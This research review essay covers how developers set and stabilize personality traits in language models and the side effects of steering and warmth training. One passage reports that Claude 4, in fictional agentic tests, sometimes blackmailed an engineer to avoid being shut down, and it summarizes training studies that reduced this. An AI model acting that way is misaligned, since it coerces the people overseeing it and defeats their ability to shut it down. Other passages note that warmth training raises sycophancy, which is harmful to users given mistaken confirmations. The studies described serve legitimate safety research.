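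Capping holds only one direction in place, so a model could stay close to its default persona and still become more optimistic over 40 messages. There is less evidence on particular traits, and it shows both increases and decreases. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas meant to show a trait strongly gave nearly the same self-reports at turn 18 as at turn 6, but observers' ratings of the trait in their text fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients had very stable scores on a symptom questionnaire from one conversation to another, but after nine neutral exchanges in the same conversation, four of five models reported more severe symptoms.

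Whether a trait setting lasts through a conversation also depends on how the developer applies it. Baines and colleagues lowered openness in Llama 3.1 8B with a system prompt, with activation capping and with one of their adapters, then tracked it for 15 turns. The system prompt worked at first, but openness drifted back to its normal level. Under capping and under the adapter it stayed low throughout, and the adapter's text was slightly more coherent. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research that found a model's attention mechanism draws less on the system prompt as a conversation grows, which may explain the difference. A vector or adapter, by contrast, acts on every new token.

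The openness test used only 20 conversations per method, and Baines and colleagues didn't adjust the three methods to start at the same level. Its results therefore support a claim about which settings last, but not about which is strongest. The test also covered only openness, and a stable average for that trait doesn't guarantee one for optimism, particularly in the emotional conversations that move models furthest from their default.

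### New training

Developers keep training their models, and a trait setting may not hold after more training. Jin and colleagues had to use a very different strength for their control after they trained the model further. Zeng and colleagues think their results are better described as a map of a model's traits than as a set of sliders, and they leave open whether the map still holds after fine-tuning.

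Adapters may tolerate some change in the underlying model. Baines and colleagues mixed the weights of a chat model with those of its pretrained version, and their adapters still worked when the chat model made up only a quarter of the mixture. Scores got worse when its share was smaller, possibly because the mixed model could no longer handle multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence about whether adapters would still work after training that teaches the model something new.

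Companies also hope that a character trained in some situations will carry over to others. Anthropic found that this had failed with Claude 4. Nearly all of that model's training in good conduct took place in ordinary chats, and it behaved badly in fictional tests where it acted as an agent with tools. In some of them, it blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4:

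| Training data | Size | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the original tests, but training on near-copies of those tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. The model trained on giving advice did best in those audits, although its training data contained only conversations, with no cases of an AI acting on its own.

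Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think that explaining the reasons for a choice carries over better than showing the choice alone. One result that supports this is that the advice data worked far less well, with misbehavior at 19 percent, without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

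A model's character can still depend on whether the prompt uses the name Claude. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test wasn't called Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behavior, before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on the same examples could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. Two models with different earlier training might likewise generalize differently from the same training data for optimism.

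It seems possible, but not routine, for a trait setting to carry over to a broad range of contexts. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### Stable patterns of changing behavior

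The dispute over human traits eventually led to a compromise. In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a personality consists partly of stable "if–then" patterns, in which a person's behavior varies with the situation in a consistent way. One person may be quiet in meetings and talkative with friends while another is the reverse, and both might get the same average score for extraversion.

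Some findings on language models support the original trait view. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models' Big Five scores hardly changed when researchers repeated the questionnaire under neutral conditions. The lasting effect of Baines and colleagues' adapter also supports this view. But the scores in *PTCBENCH* did change when the researchers placed a model in different locations or described events to it. These changes were limited in the models themselves and much larger in agents built from them with the AutoGen framework, whose conscientiousness scores fell by almost 20 points in several locations.

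Other evidence suggests that situations shape behavior more than traits do. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that the story around a task explains several times more of the variation in models' behavior than the persona they are given. A persona's effects carried over from one story to another when the words describing it corresponded to actions. An instruction to "check the figures before encouraging anyone" may therefore hold better than one to "be realistic". *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had older models play a set of characters and ranked the characters by how strongly they expressed each value. The rankings changed more with the topic of conversation than they do among people.

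*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) draws on Mischel and Shoda's theory and proposes treating a model's trait as a distribution that depends on the input. This fits the evidence better than a single number does. But a distribution can be wide because the model responds differently to different situations while staying consistent within each one, or because its answers are noisy. Researchers can distinguish these only by repeating each situation several times.

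On the if–then view, a good setting may need to vary with the situation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that a fixed description of a person doesn't specify which side of that person a situation brings out, so the model has to fill that in. A description could include the if–then pattern, but steering with a constant coefficient adds the same vector in every situation. The baker may want a chatbot that is encouraging after a bad week and strict about the accounts. That would take at least two settings, each calibrated separately, and a way to detect which situation applies.

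## Side effects, and what they mean for control

A setting that lasts through a whole conversation may still change more than the trait it is named for. Some side effects are welcome, such as calmer replies to an impossible puzzle, but others make a model less accurate or alter its decisions.

### Refusals and distress

The Big Five adapters from *Persona Cartography* also changed which requests Llama 3.1 8B refused. Lowering agreeableness made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The description of agreeableness used in training covers trust and compliance, but it also covers altruism, which may explain this result. Raising agreeableness made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless ones.

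Raising conscientiousness alone had only small effects. When Baines and colleagues raised both conscientiousness and agreeableness, the model complied with fewer harmful requests and refused almost no additional harmless ones. They chose this pair after seeing how each adapter performed alone on a smaller version of the same test, and they also varied the adapters' scales. The result therefore needs repeating on other tests, and part of the improvement may come from using the agreeableness adapter at a smaller scale.

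The adapter that suppresses neuroticism had a welcome calming effect on Gemma 3 27B. It was tested in Baines and colleagues' eight-turn conversations about impossible problems, where replies can descend into pleas such as "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP". The adapter lowered both the average frustration, as scored by a judge, and the share of very frustrated replies. These scores measure only how frustrated the text sounds. A developer would also want to know whether the calmer model still tells the user that it is stuck.

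### Warmth and accuracy

The most thorough study of a harmful side effect is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies rewritten by GPT-4o, which was instructed to make each reply warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

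The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the model and test. Warmth training added 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
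| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These averages are at or below the low end of the 10 to 30 point increases given in the paper's abstract, but they are still large for a change that was supposed to affect only style. Extra warmth reduces accuracy most for users like a discouraged baker who feels sure that sales will double.

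Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and on MMLU, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these tests could conclude that the models' ability and safety were intact.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations for the errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better. Their error rates fell by as much as 13 points and rose by at most 3, so training on rewritten replies doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also increased errors, though less consistently. When the user stated a false belief, the increase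 reached 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 points in Llama 70B.

The researchers defined a warm style as including "validating language", so the training examples may have taught the models to endorse users' beliefs as well as to sound friendly. The results therefore don't show that every kind of warmth reduces accuracy. Ogasawara and colleagues found a similar link when they turned sycophancy down, which made their model much less warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree warmly but honestly, as a skilled therapist might. It is unknown whether this would preserve both qualities.

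### Emotions and decisions

An emotional setting can change what a model chooses as well as how it writes. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and fitted a curve to its choices:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔ + *b*))

Here Δ is the gamble's average payoff minus the sure amount. For a 10 percent chance of $100 against a sure $5, Δ is $10 − $5 = $5. τ measures how strongly the model responds to the payoffs, and *b* measures its general leaning toward or away from gambling. If τ is 1 and *b* is 0, the model takes this gamble 99 percent of the time. If *b* falls to −5, it does so half the time, though a large enough payoff would still lead it to gamble. If τ falls to zero, the payoffs no longer affect its choice.

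With reasoning on and no emotion induced, the model started gambling almost exactly where Δ rose above zero. When the prompt described the model as afraid, it almost never gambled at any payoff tested, even with milder wording. Anger in the prompt made it accept gambles that were worse on average than the sure amount. Emotion vectors changed its choices more gradually and left it responsive to the payoffs, but their effects were smaller and less reliable.

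The prompt led the model to reason that the user wanted it to show fear and that it should therefore avoid gambles, while the vector made the reasoning itself sound frightened. Tak and colleagues found that for many tasks, steering was largely cosmetic unless the model reasoned before answering.

Giving a chatbot an anxious personality for entertainment could therefore change its advice too. If the baker asked that chatbot about the lease, it might advise against renewal however good the accounts looked. But emotional settings don't always affect choices. The description-based vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues tested didn't change models' risk-taking, so a developer has to test the particular model and setting.

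### How common side effects are, and whether anyone can forecast them

These studies each measured a few chosen side effects, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured many at once in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered each of three open models (4 to 12 billion parameters) toward 47 to 52 behaviors, at strengths that left the text intact. A judge scored every reply from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors, including conciseness, initiative and disclosure of uncertainty.

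Depending on the model, 33 to 50 percent of the behavior pairs showed a significant side effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few exceeded one point in the smallest model. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points, so the side effects can't be explained by disturbing the activations in general.

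One pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in the effects. At one end, the model explained more and took more initiative, and at the other it became terse. Response length explained at most 19 percent of the links between behaviors, so the pattern involves more than word count. About half of the significant side effects remained after the researchers removed this pattern.

The side effects between two traits can also depend on which one is steered. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences. It explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best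 of several refinements explained 23 percent.

Ong and colleagues instead forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered replies. They learned a matrix **W** that predicts how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and a linear probe **r** that detects each behavior there:

forecast effect = (**Wv**) · **r**

Suppose the steering vector **v** is (1, 0), and the probe for disclosing uncertainty is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, which suggests that steering will increase disclosure. But if **W** turns **v** into (0.5, 1), the forecast is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a decrease. Swapping the roles of the two behaviors can also change the forecast, because the method uses the vector of the steered behavior and the probe of the affected one.

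Among the 10 percent of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time. The method was worse at predicting size. A behavior's average sensitivity to other vectors better predicted which effects would be largest, but measuring that average requires steering experiments.

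Forecasting needed at most about 2,000 ordinary replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full measurement, so it is useful for deciding what to test first. But if it predicted ten side effects of a warmth vector, it would probably get the direction of two or three wrong, so it can't replace the tests. The scores also depend on the judge model. A second model agreed closely with it, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 prominent behaviors.

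### The cost compared with prompting

Side effects count against steering only if other methods produce the same trait with fewer of them. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts. They scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept and averaged the losses on 11 other measures, covering fluency, ability, safety and reliability.

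No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing larger losses. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects, although some weak settings slightly improved other measures. The next table shows results for the smaller model at one strength per method. Each quality is scored from 0 to 2, and the last four columns show how much relevance and fluency fell.

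| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's trained steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

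Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at equal coherence and found that their trained steering did at least as well as prompting. On the wider range of measures, trained steering appears to have worse side effects. The mean-difference vector did worst, with a weak effect and a large loss of fluency, particularly when users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

However, the concepts came from a catalog of features inside Gemma. They were not character traits, and some concerned code or mathematics. Working an unrelated concept into a reply naturally pulls it away from the question, whereas almost any question can be answered somewhat more warmly. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about fluency and the ranking of methods than about how much a trait setting would reduce relevance.

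### Controls or instruments for study

Researchers disagree about what to do with methods that work but have side effects. Baines and colleagues want many independent settings that specify a model's character precisely. Models already advise millions of people, and their character will matter more as AI does more of the world's work. A prompt can lose its effect during a conversation, and retraining a model for every new character is slow and expensive. Adjustable adapters would avoid both problems.

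Their results give this hope some support. When they combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion, each trait ended up close to the level its adapter produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. They could also scale openness and neuroticism roughly independently in Llama 3.1 8B.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* adds a practical argument for letting users set the traits. Five traits, each set high or low, make 32 combinations, and training a model for each would be wasteful. Five vectors can cover them all, and adding these delayed a 50-token reply by less than 5 milliseconds. The system would restrict each slider to a tested range in which a measure of the text's unpredictability rises by less than 50 percent and a measure of its quality falls by less than 25 percent.

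Those limits are loose. In the paper's main test with three traits, unpredictability rose by 46 percent and quality fell by 23 percent, which only just met them. Neither limit covers flattery or advice. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained also did well on most standard tests.

Zeng and colleagues argue that trait vectors are more useful for studying a model than for controlling it. A vector can reveal which traits a model shows by default, which it could show and which are hard to induce, even if nobody can set a trait to exactly 40 out of 100. For example, steering could amplify nearly all of the ten therapy traits that their psychologist considered undesirable, including premature reassurance. A company planning a therapy chatbot would learn which faults to watch for without giving anyone a way to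 adjust them. Zeng and colleagues advise against steering in therapy, education, law or medicine without expert review, human oversight and further tests.

Their experiments are weaker evidence against controls than this advice might suggest, because they combined traits only at maximum strength and tested vectors but not adapters. They also left out a comparison with random vectors, which is needed even when a vector is used only for study.

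The disagreement depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do. A game designer who wants a gloomy innkeeper can read a few replies and try another setting, and a small loss of accuracy hardly matters. A medical chatbot can do serious harm if a warmer tone leads it to confirm a patient's false belief. The evidence supports adjustable traits for the game and Zeng and colleagues' caution for the medical chatbot. Developers who want to offer controls still have to study the model first, because the safe range for warmth depends on what else warmth changes.

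### Who should set the value

The developer, the business that builds a product on the model and the person using it may all want different settings. OpenAI addresses such conflicts in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes three kinds of rule:

- Neither businesses nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and illegal acts.
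- Tone and style are defaults that can shift without an explicit request, for example when the model adapts to the way a user writes.
- Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI's reason is that a change of factual stance should be visible.

OpenAI also promises never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override the defaults for objectivity and neutrality, but intentional deception violates OpenAI's usage policies.

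The distinction between tone and factual stance makes sense because users can judge only the tone. The baker can tell within a few replies whether a chatbot is too cheerful, but can't tell whether the 60 percent chance of survival it gave the bakery should have been 50. The baker will see only one outcome, and it would take about 100 to distinguish a 10-point error clearly from chance. If the true rate is 50 percent, the survival rate in a sample of 100 similar bakeries has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so a 10-point error is two standard errors.

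A hidden belief setting is most worrying when the business running the chatbot gains from it. Suppose the baker's landlord runs the chatbot and has turned up its optimism. Its replies might all be polite and plausible, but its higher estimate of the bakery's prospects could persuade the baker to renew a lease that will probably lose money. It is fair for the landlord to choose how the chatbot talks, but the baker needs to know if the landlord has changed its forecasts.

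Writing separate rules for tone and belief doesn't separate the two inside the model, however. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, system prompts that asked only for a warmer style could still increase factual errors. OpenAI's rules allow a model's warmth to change without an explicit request, which could make its answers to a user less accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the Model Spec fully and that training can teach them unintended behavior.

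A reasonable division would let users choose the tone within a range that the developer has tested for accuracy, including in conversations with sad or mistaken users. Forecasts should depend on evidence about outcomes, not anyone's taste. The baker could still ask for a best-case estimate, because the request makes clear what the number means. Businesses could adjust both tone and forecasts, provided they tell users when they have changed the forecasts.

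### Open models

Rules about who may set a trait work only while a company controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can change its character without permission. The paper on personality sliders warns that people could reverse or repurpose its method to make a model deceptive or manipulative. Steering also takes fewer resources than retraining, so more people could misuse it.

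People who have a model's weights can already retrain it, and the basic steering method is public. Keeping new research secret would therefore offer limited protection and make it harder for outsiders to discover dangerous side effects. Ong and colleagues similarly argue for publishing their forecasting method because it gives little extra power to someone who can already steer the model.

Ready-made harmful settings save a misuser the work of building and testing them. Zeng and colleagues plan to publish their harmless materials and share the sensitive ones only for legitimate research. This seems a sensible compromise, though a determined person could still recreate the withheld materials. A developer who plans to release a model's weights therefore needs to test the characters that other people could give the model, as well as its default persona.
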